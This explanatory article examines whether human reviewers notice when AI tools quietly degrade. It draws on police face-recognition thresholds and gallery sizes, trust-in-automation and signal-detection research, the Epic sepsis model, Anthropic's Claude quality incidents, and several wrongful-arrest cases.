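# Do human overseers lower their trust when an AI tool quietly degrades?

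## What does it mean for a person to trust an AI tool the right amount?

Human oversight of an AI tool means that a person, called the reviewer or overseer, must accept, reject or check the tool's output before anyone acts on it. Police forces use face-search software this way, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for applications it classes as high-risk. The arrangement depends on the assumption that reviewers will rely on a tool less once it becomes less accurate. That assumption is least secure when a tool degrades quietly, meaning that its accuracy falls without any message, alarm or visible fault, as when a police force begins to submit poorer images. Engineers and psychologists have studied the wider problem for decades, mostly under the heading of trust in automation, and they distinguish several concepts that everyday speech treats as one.

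### What a face search gives the reviewer

Suppose a police analyst has a still from a shop's security camera. She submits it to a face search, which compares it with a database of faces and returns the fifty most similar photographs, ranked. She must then say whether any of them shows the suspect.

The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes how software produces such a list. The software finds the face in the picture, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 pixels on a side, which is too small to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then converts the square into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on labelled photographs of tens of thousands of people or more, taken in varying light and poses and at different ages, so that pictures of the same person yield similar templates and pictures of different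 people yield dissimilar ones. The search usually compares the template of the shop image with every template in the gallery, the database of faces. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the two templates are. The software then sorts the faces by score, and those with the highest scores form the candidate list.

Similarity scores are not probabilities, though they can look like them. Each developer uses its own scale, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 19,000 or 2 to 3, and no standard governs what the values mean. A score of 0.92 therefore does not mean there is a 92% chance that the analyst has the right man. It would if the score were a calibrated confidence, meaning that 92% of matches with that score proved correct. A low score is ambiguous too, since an out-of-focus picture of the right person can score as low as a sharp picture of a stranger.

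Some systems apply a threshold, a score below which the software reports no match. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the effect of changing the threshold, using the software behind Britain's Police National Database and a gallery of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches for people in the gallery and returned nobody in searches for people who were not in it. At 0.80, it found the right person in 99.0% of the first kind of search and returned a stranger in 2.7% of the second. At 0.70, the figures were 99.8% and 32.6%. Most of the test photographs were of good quality, so the software would do worse with images from a shop camera.

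Criminal investigators usually don't use a threshold, because a weak match may be their only lead. The National Academies give the example of a heavily blurred photograph for which one algorithm ranked the right person 16th, and another 42nd, in a gallery of 12 million. Without a threshold, the search returns a full list even if the suspect has never been in the gallery, so the analyst has to reject the weak matches that a threshold would otherwise remove. Even if she wrongly accepts only 1% of the strangers she looks at, she has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of accepting at least one in a list of fifty.

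### Reliability, trust and reliance

A tool's reliability is the share of its outputs that are correct in the conditions where people are using it. According to the National Academies, the leading facial recognition algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9% of searches of a 12-million-person mugshot database when the photographs met police standards, but accuracy falls sharply when they do not.

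*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The definition includes these conditions because an analyst who could effortlessly verify every match would not need trust. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it on a scale.

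Reliance is what the person does with the output, and researchers measure it by how often people follow the advice. Lee and See place trust early in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Workload, time and the person's confidence in their own skill, among other things, also affect what the person ends up doing. The analyst may doubt the software and still go with its first candidate because forty more searches are waiting. She may also trust it and check everything because her department insists. Another much-cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, reconciles them by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. When a tool degrades, researchers therefore can't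 conclude from a drop in someone's trust rating that they followed the tool less, or from steady reliance that they noticed nothing.

An experiment that measured both gives the distinction some numbers. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort images into two classes, either real photographs against AI-generated ones or abstract shapes of two types. Each image came with a suggested answer that participants believed to be an AI's, though the researchers had constructed it, which let them control exactly when it was wrong. Participants rated their trust and distrust at intervals on a seven-point scale, and the researchers separately counted how often each answer agreed with the advice. The counts fill the four cells that any reviewer's decisions can fall into:

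| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: 19,288 decisions (85.5%) | Under-reliance: 3,266 decisions (14.5%) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: 2,595 decisions (45.2%) | Appropriate rejection: 3,147 decisions (54.8%) |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. In the 45% figure, "following" means only that the final answer matched the advice, and with two possible answers, some participants would have made the same mistake unaided.

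Calibrated trust rises and falls with the tool's actual reliability. The term is common but often used loosely. Peters and Scharlau cite a systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues in which 75% of articles on appropriate trust in AI did not define it or any similar concept. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes poor calibration as trusting a tool more or less than it merits. Measuring calibration only once can mislead, because someone who always expects a tool to be right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated whenever its accuracy happens to be 80%. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large fall in capability produces only a small fall in trust. A study of quiet degradation therefore has to test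 resolution by changing the tool's reliability and measuring whether trust and reliance change.

The right amount of trust also may not be a point on a single scale. Peters and Scharlau argue that trust and distrust are related but separate, so a person can depend on a tool and still be wary of it, using its output while double-checking parts of it. Police departments ask the analyst to do roughly this.

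### Catching an error and noticing a decline

A person with calibrated trust can still make a wrong decision in a particular case. Suppose the analyst's images are so poor that she can see nothing in them, and the software's first candidate is right nine times in ten. Her most accurate policy is then to follow it every time, although one case in ten will fall in the over-reliance cell of the table. Her trust is calibrated, but she has no way to tell which output is wrong.

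A reviewer can catch a wrong output using evidence from that case alone. For example, they might reject a face match because a scar appears in only one of the photographs, or because a record places the candidate in another city. To notice that wrong outputs have become more common, the reviewer needs some tally across weeks or months, and usually ground-truth feedback, meaning that they learn afterwards whether the output was correct.

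A reviewer can catch a tool's individual errors without knowing how often it errs, or know its error rate without being able to tell which answers are wrong. One analyst rejects every wrong candidate by eye but never counts them, so she doesn't know that they have doubled since spring. This does no harm until she can't judge a pair of images herself and relies on the software's ranking. Her estimate of its accuracy is then months out of date. Her supervisor learns from an audit that the first candidate is now wrong in three cases out of ten, up from one. He knows that the unit should rely on the software less, but he can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

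The nearest published idea is Lee and See's temporal specificity. A person whose trust has high temporal specificity adjusts it to moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do, including changes in context. When specificity is low, trust reflects only long-term changes. Both concern the tool's capability, over different time scales, and neither describes noticing an error in a single case, such as seeing that the man in photograph 7 has the wrong ears.

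### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. Suppose the department's files show that the top candidate was in prison on the day of the theft. A complacent analyst never opens the file, while a biased one reads the dates and reports a match anyway, assuming the file is wrong.

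Researchers disagree on how sharply to distinguish complacency from automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, find the literature divided and use the terms interchangeably. They also describe two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without verifying it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an analyst closes a case because a search came back empty. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency and bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central, and link complacency to situations where other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), a philosophical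 paper, calls the whole range automation bias and divides it by what the person knew. In weak automation bias, which the paper likens to complacency, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that was within easy reach. In strong automation bias, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway.

When a tool is getting worse, it is useful to distinguish reviewers by what they know. A complacent reviewer gathers no evidence of the decline, so a procedure that makes her check the tool's work should help. A biased reviewer has the evidence but discounts it, so making her check again may change little.

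### Seeing better and leaning differently

Suppose an analyst begins to reject more of the software's wrong candidates. She may have become better at telling faces apart, or she may simply be saying "no" more often. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence, separates the two possibilities. It assumes that each pair of photographs gives the reviewer an impression of likeness that varies from pair to pair along a bell curve, and that she accepts a match when the impression exceeds some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curve for true matches and the curve for false ones, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that she leans towards "match", and a positive c that she leans towards "no match". In the form that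 Peters and Scharlau use,

share of true matches accepted = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of false matches accepted = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) about 0.16. Give an analyst 100 true matches and 100 false ones to judge:

| | d′ | c | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 84 | 16 |
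| Leans towards "match" | 2 | −0.5 | 93 | 31 |
| Leans towards "no match" | 2 | 0.5 | 69 | 7 |
| Sees better | 3 | 0 | 93 | 7 |

In the second and third rows, only the cut-off has moved. The analyst makes fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other, but she is no better or worse at telling faces apart. Someone who counted only false matches would confuse the cautious analyst in the third row with the improved one in the fourth, because both accept 7 false matches, and would miss that the cautious analyst rejects 24 more true matches. In practice, people who compare faces for a long stretch drift towards answering "match", according to the National Academies, so they miss fewer true pairs and accept more false ones.

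A change in c can nonetheless be the right response to a tool that has got worse. If p is the share of the software's proposed matches that are correct, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′. For an analyst with d′ = 2 and software that is right 90% of the time, c is about −1.1. She accepts nearly every candidate, but so few are wrong that she accepts only about 5 false matches per 100 cases. If the software falls to 60% without her being told and she keeps the old cut-off, she accepts about 22. If she notices and moves her cut-off to −0.2, she accepts about 9, while the true matches she rejects rise from 1 to 7 and her d′ stays at 2. In police work, a false match that ends in an arrest does far more harm than a lost lead, so the best cut-off is stricter than these figures, both before and after the decline.

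## How can an AI tool get worse without its users being told?

A tool can become less accurate even if nobody changes its code. It may become less reliable when a police force starts to submit darker images, search for different people or use a bigger gallery. Whoever runs the tool can also change its threshold or install an update that introduces new errors. Reviewers may learn of these changes late or never, and they get little warning from the output because a bad candidate list has the same layout as a good one.

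### Poorer images

Blur brings the right person's similarity score down closer to those of strangers. If the system applies a threshold, more searches return no matches, and the analyst may notice that. Without a threshold, she still gets a full list, but the right person is further down or missing.

Suppose the software ranks the right person first in 99% of searches with sharp images and 50% of searches with blurred ones. If blurred images rise from 10% to 40% of those a unit submits, the unit's overall success rate falls from 94% to 79%, even though the software and its accuracy on each type of image haven't changed.

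When the National Physical Laboratory ran the Police National Database software without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Even with the laboratory's good test photographs, a small second face in the background sometimes caused a false recognition, and the testers marked the eyes by hand and reran some searches that looked odd. Police users submit harder images than the laboratory did. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, reported that some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

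The gallery photographs can be poor too. Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectors judged a "sizeable portion" of the images collected between 2019 and 2024 unusable for forensic face searches. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the 2% match rate to such images. Both findings show that police systems contain bad pictures, but not how far accuracy fell or when.

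A force could adjust its threshold to suit the new images, but only if somebody realises that the images have changed. The National Physical Laboratory notes that similarity scores shift with image quality and that the threshold may therefore need tuning.

### Different people

Most models work better on some groups of people than on others, so their average accuracy changes with the mix of people they are used on. For example, the National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database software by searching for people who were not in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.80, the software wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women.

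The Laboratory also calculated how the overall rate would vary with the caseload, this time at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for men and women from each of the three ethnic groups, 34% of searches for people outside the gallery would return a stranger. With the ethnic mix of the census for England and Wales, the figure would be 15%, and with the mix of people police arrest, 13%. A unit whose caseload shifted from the arrest mix to the equal mix would get more than twice as many false leads from these searches, even with the same software, gallery and threshold.

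The best-known case of a changed population comes from hospitals. Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model uses measurements such as temperature, pulse and laboratory results, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) attributes these alerts to the change in patients that came with Covid-19. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of the first Covid patients, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.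 The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

A count of alerts doesn't show how many were wrong, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because many of the new patients were gravely ill. The episode was also fairly easy to notice for a decline in performance, because the alert rate doubled. If the new patients' sepsis had produced unusually low scores, the model would have missed more cases and staff would have received fewer alerts.

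Hospitals can look for such changes themselves, but many don't. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and only 44% had checked for bias. A hospital can start checking before it knows patients' outcomes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri et al., 2025) used records from seven Toronto hospitals to test a monitor that compares incoming patients' data with earlier data. Retraining the model whenever the monitor detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic. However, a shift in the data doesn't always mean that a model has got worse, since it may still predict accurately for patients who differ from those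 it was trained on.

### A larger gallery

Every face added to a gallery is another chance for a stranger to resemble the person in the picture. Suppose the software has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, meaning that it wrongly reports a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons between different people. A search of a gallery of 1 million then yields about 10 false matches. If the right person is in the gallery half the time, and the software finds him in 90% of those cases, the average search also yields 0.45 correct matches. The share of reported matches that are correct is therefore

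0.45 / (0.45 + 10) ≈ 4.3%

Now the force expands the gallery to 5 million. The false matches rise to about 50 per search, and the share becomes

0.45 / (0.45 + 50) ≈ 0.9%

The software and the screen are the same. A bigger gallery will probably contain the right person more often, which helps a little, but even if it always contained him, the share would reach only 1.8%.

Real systems often cap the number of candidates they show the analyst. With a cap of 20, she still sees about 10 names from the search of 1 million faces. The search of 5 million fills all 20 places and leaves out about 30 other faces that passed the threshold. At most 2.3% of the names she sees are then correct (0.45 / 20), compared with 0.9% without the cap. The 2.3% figure assumes that the right person always scores high enough to stay on the list.

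If the system has no threshold and always returns 50 faces, she can't detect the expansion from the length of the list. But the strangers on the list will resemble the suspect more, because they are now the closest faces among 5 million instead of 1 million, so she will find them harder to reject by eye.

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police search it around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the official tests. The National Physical Laboratory's test gallery was about a hundredth the size of the database. Other things being equal, police searches at the same threshold would return strangers more often than the test searches did.

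Biometric Update (2025) reported that police have also begun to search the UK's passport and immigration databases, which together hold an estimated 150 million photographs. If the false match rate stayed the same, searching that many photographs would produce about eight times as many false matches per search as the Police National Database. This figure is calculated, not measured, and different software or better photographs would change it. Still, an officer who had learned from searching custody photographs how far to trust a close resemblance would need to be more sceptical when searching passport photographs.

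### A changed threshold

Whoever sets the threshold decides how many wrong matches reviewers must handle. For the Police National Database, a chief constable sets it for every force on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK. The Home Office issues no guidance on the threshold, according to a minister's answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026).

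In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the National Physical Laboratory's work that the facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed its decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed the episode from the Council's documents. According to those documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces described "a once effective tactic" that now gave results of limited benefit.

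The forces had a point, because a higher threshold removes correct matches along with wrong ones. It is unclear how many correct matches the police lost. In the Laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches found by only about 7 percentage points, whereas the police lost three quarters of their results. Most of those lost results may have been strangers, or the right people may have had low scores because police images are worse than test images. In the second case, the higher threshold did remove many real leads. The Council's percentages can't settle this, because they measure possible matches, not correct ones. The Council would have had to identify the people in a sample of the lost matches to find out. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, questioned whether convenience could justify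 the lower setting and doubted that the argument would survive legal scrutiny.

Officers noticed the stricter setting because their searches returned no matches. A looser setting is harder to recognise as a decline because it produces more leads. A reviewer who judges the tool by the number of leads may think it has improved even though a smaller share of its matches are correct.

The Home Office and the Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office has disclosed that, at that threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. If that figure comes from the Laboratory's published test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. At 0.75, the software returned a stranger in 13.1% of searches for people outside the gallery, about five times the rate at 0.80. More recent figures also suggest a low threshold.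 Of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspection findings relayed by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. That figure and the Council's 56% may be based on different ways of counting searches.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data in the UK, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

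In its defence, the Home Office says that a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every possible match before anyone acts on it. It added that police had reissued their training and guidance after the tests, and that forces must treat a match as intelligence and look for other evidence. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But this defence leaves reviewers to catch any extra errors that a lower threshold lets through, and they can allow for those errors properly only if they know where the threshold is. The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm, which the Laboratory found could run at settings with no statistically significant bias. In March 2026 the minister said that police would begin operational tests of it in the coming months.

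### Updates and faults

New software is usually better on average than the software it replaces, but it can still make more errors for some groups than for others. The Home Office updated the Police National Database's search algorithm in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report that tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across ethnic groups. An operator who heard only about the sevenfold improvement would have had no reason to be more cautious with photographs of women. Avoiding updates does not solve the problem. The database still ran version 5.5 when the Laboratory tested it, while the vendor had reached version 5.9 and told Biometric Update that its later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

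Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, explained how an update that improves a tool can worsen the decisions people make with it. With practice, a reviewer learns where the tool errs. She may have found that it is weak on photographs taken in profile but reliable on frontal ones, so she checks only the profiles. If an update fixes the profiles but introduces mistakes on some frontal photographs, she wastes effort checking profiles that are now correct and accepts the new errors unchecked.

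They proposed measuring this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The new one is right in 850 of those 900 and in 80 of the other 100, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. The compatibility score is 850/900, or about 94%. Of the new version's 70 errors, 50 are in cases where the reviewer has learned from experience to rely on the tool.

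In experiments with online workers on a simplified task, Bansal and colleagues found that incompatible updates, which introduce errors the old version did not make, could lower the joint performance of person and AI even when the AI alone became more accurate. Ordinary retraining on more data often produced such updates. As a remedy, they penalized these new errors during training, which usually reduced overall accuracy somewhat. The workers had little time to relearn the tool, so the harm might fade in a job where people use one version for months and find out when it was wrong.

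Sometimes an update contains a fault. In the summer of 2025, many programmers complained that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. By late August they were widely sharing examples online, and some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately limiting quality or had swapped the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The answers had become worse, but the cause was three unrelated faults that Anthropic eventually found in the systems that run the model.

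The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that it initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, one version of the model, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The second, a misconfiguration of certain servers, corrupted some answers from 25 August. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and affected a smaller model for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Because each fault had different symptoms on different machines, the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

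Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began, and credited users' detailed reports with helping to isolate the problems. In *Anthropic*, the programmer Willison quotes the company's explanation that its own tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults had appeared. Users' complaints had become widespread by late August, around the time the first fault spread and the others began. It is doubtful that anyone could have noticed the first fault in the preceding weeks, when it affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

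Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, who review the code the model writes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning before each answer to reduce delays, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

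Anthropic announced only the first of these changes. A message in the product explained the new default, and Anthropic later added notices at startup and a more visible control, but most users kept the default. Some may have preferred the faster answers. The second change got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and the company's internal use. The third showed no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one of them. Staff had often used a different version of the product from customers, and Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the public version.

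Users again complained before Anthropic had an explanation. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic began to investigate in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Some customers complain every month, even when nothing is wrong, and their complaints don't show how many others noticed no difference. Programmers can also run the code and often find out within minutes that it fails. Many other reviewers don't get such quick feedback, and a police analyst who passes on a wrong face match may never learn how the case ended.

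## What did police do when face searches named the wrong person?

By June 2026, US police were known to have wrongfully arrested at least 15 people after relying on an incorrect face-search result, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The ACLU is a campaign group that represents several of them. Much of the evidence comes from its lawsuits and complaints, so it is one side's account, and courts have yet to test most of it. The cases still give an unusually detailed picture of what reviewers knew and did.

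### Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl under twelve out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The next day an officer used his phone to take two photographs of the security footage on a computer screen. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon alleges that police used these photographs for the face search, although they could have exported a clean copy of the video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, and photographing a screen adds glare and loses detail.

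A sergeant at the larger Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, James Walters, had the pictures searched. According to the ACLU's June announcement, the search used Florida's statewide system, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, then recorded "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber. The 93% was a similarity score, not a probability. Dillon's lawyers believe Walters never told O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned, how the others had scored or how poor the pictures were.

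O'Connell had several chances to discover the mistake. The restaurant's manager had told him that the man was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. When O'Connell phoned him, Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls O'Connell replying, "I'm convinced it's you." O'Connell also requested records from automatic number-plate readers, which had detected neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county in the three days around the incident. These records did not support the match and did not depend on anyone's opinion of Dillon's face, though they prove little because he could have come in another car or by a road without a reader.

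The manager then picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six and wrote that she was completely sure. O'Connell cited her choice and the 93% match in his application for an arrest warrant. Dillon alleges that O'Connell left out the phone call, the plate search, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer. The case file has no entries for the six months before the application, so haste does not explain the omissions. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

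If the allegations are true, this is closer to automation bias than to complacency, since O'Connell looked for other evidence and went ahead even though it didn't fit. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office supplied the match, has said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if a detective offered him a face-search hit as probable cause, the reasonable grounds American police need for an arrest (Biometric Update, *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*).

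### Kimberlee Williams

In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated SunTrust bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. An investigator at the bank sent a security-camera picture to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. According to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, someone on the list ran the picture through face-recognition software and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The bank's investigator compared her old arrest photographs with the security pictures and decided she was the impostor.

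He mentioned the software in his first memo, to Montgomery County police, which the ACLU (2026) quotes in a letter to the department. Ten days later he wrote to detectives in two other counties that "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", but did not say how. Kristine Mays, a detective in Anne Arundel County, copied that sentence into her report. She compared the photographs herself, noted that Williams had previous arrests for writing bad cheques, and applied for a warrant. From the memo alone, Mays could not have known that a face search was involved, so she could not allow for its errors.

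Mays could have asked, though, and a colleague did have doubts. On 20 April 2020, a Montgomery County detective wrote in an email, copied to Mays, that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and that the police would need a separate verification. The ACLU (2026), in its letter to Mays's police chief, treats this email as a warning she ignored. The dates weaken that criticism a little, because her charging document is dated 8 April, twelve days before the email. But she still had 14 months to act on the email before the arrest in June 2021. Montgomery County also charged Williams, apparently without the verification its detective had wanted.

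Mays's records showed addresses in Oklahoma and Ohio and no link to Maryland. Public Facebook posts placed Williams in Oklahoma at the relevant time. Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors in three counties dropped their charges. Unlike O'Connell, Mays seems to have collected almost nothing that could have contradicted the match. This resembles complacency, but she may have been trusting a bank investigator's word rather than the software's track record.

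### Angela Lipps, Alvi Choudhury and Alain Vizcay Osorio

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, had never been to North Dakota when a face search returned her as a lead in a Fargo bank-fraud investigation. According to the ACLU, a Fargo detective thought a photograph of her looked like the person in the security footage. Police arrested her at home in July 2025, and she spent five or six months in jail, depending on the account. She sued in September 2026, alleging that police had treated the search result as probable cause without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

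While looking for a burglar in Milton Keynes, Britain's Thames Valley Police searched the Police National Database with a still from a security camera. The search returned Alvi Choudhury, who lived 100 miles away in Southampton and had no convictions. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before, and it was taken more than four years before the burglary. His solicitor, Gould, argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that officers saw two Asian men and overlooked clear differences between their faces. Hampshire officers arrested Choudhury at Thames Valley's request and held him for almost ten hours. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the still. Their task was easier than their colleagues' because they could compare the still with Choudhury himself instead of an old photograph,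 but somebody could have done that before the arrest.

Osorio's case has produced the clearest legal ruling so far. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified him as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He accuses Kilmer of relying solely on face recognition, although the department's policy treats a match only as a lead. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit.

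On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that Kilmer did not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued unless they violated clearly established law. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) relays the ruling from Reuters. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the allegations would amount to a violation if true, so Osorio must still prove what Kilmer did.

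Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The Dillon and Williams cases had the same problem. Whoever ran the search could see the original picture and the other candidates. The detective received a name, with a percentage in Dillon's case, and the judge who signed the warrant received the detective's summary. Several people reviewed each match, but later reviewers had less information with which to reject it. Another reviewer would help little in such cases unless that person could see the search itself.

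### Why a witness's choice adds so little

The manager's choice of Dillon looked like a second piece of evidence against him. In a photo line-up, police show a witness the suspect's photograph along with photographs of several "fillers", usually five people known to be innocent. The test is fair if an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. This is plausible when police found the suspect through evidence unrelated to his appearance, such as a phone record.

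A face search undermines a later line-up because the software picks people who look like the culprit. Police then choose fillers who look like the suspect, and these fillers usually resemble the culprit less than the suspect does. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, and a witness who expects to see the culprit is likely to choose him.

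Some invented figures show how much evidence is lost. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the suspect is innocent, the witness picks one of the six photographs half the time. When nobody stands out, the innocent suspect receives a sixth of those choices, or about 8% of all line-ups. Being chosen then multiplies the odds that he is guilty by

0.60 / 0.083 ≈ 7.2

Now suppose that the software found him, and that he looks so much like the culprit that the witness picks him 40% of the time. The odds rise only by a factor of

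0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the line-up, the witness's choice raises the probability of guilt to 88% in the first case and 60% in the second.

A larger gallery of photos makes this problem worse because it contains closer lookalikes. Expanding the gallery therefore makes a search less reliable and also makes the search's mistakes harder to catch in a line-up.

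A witness may not even have seen the culprit in person. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop and held him for about thirty hours. State police had searched for the thief with a still from the shop's camera, and the software had returned Williams's driving-licence photograph. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2020 that the woman who picked him from a line-up was a security contractor who had never seen the thief in person. She based her choice on the same footage that the still came from.

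Other people's visual judgements can fail in the same way. In New Jersey, a face search named Nijeer Parks, and an officer who had seen the fleeing shoplifter thought the result matched his memory. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles away and had an alibi police could have checked. In Maryland, police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm a match. The probation officer confirmed it, but retracted the identification too late to prevent the arrest.

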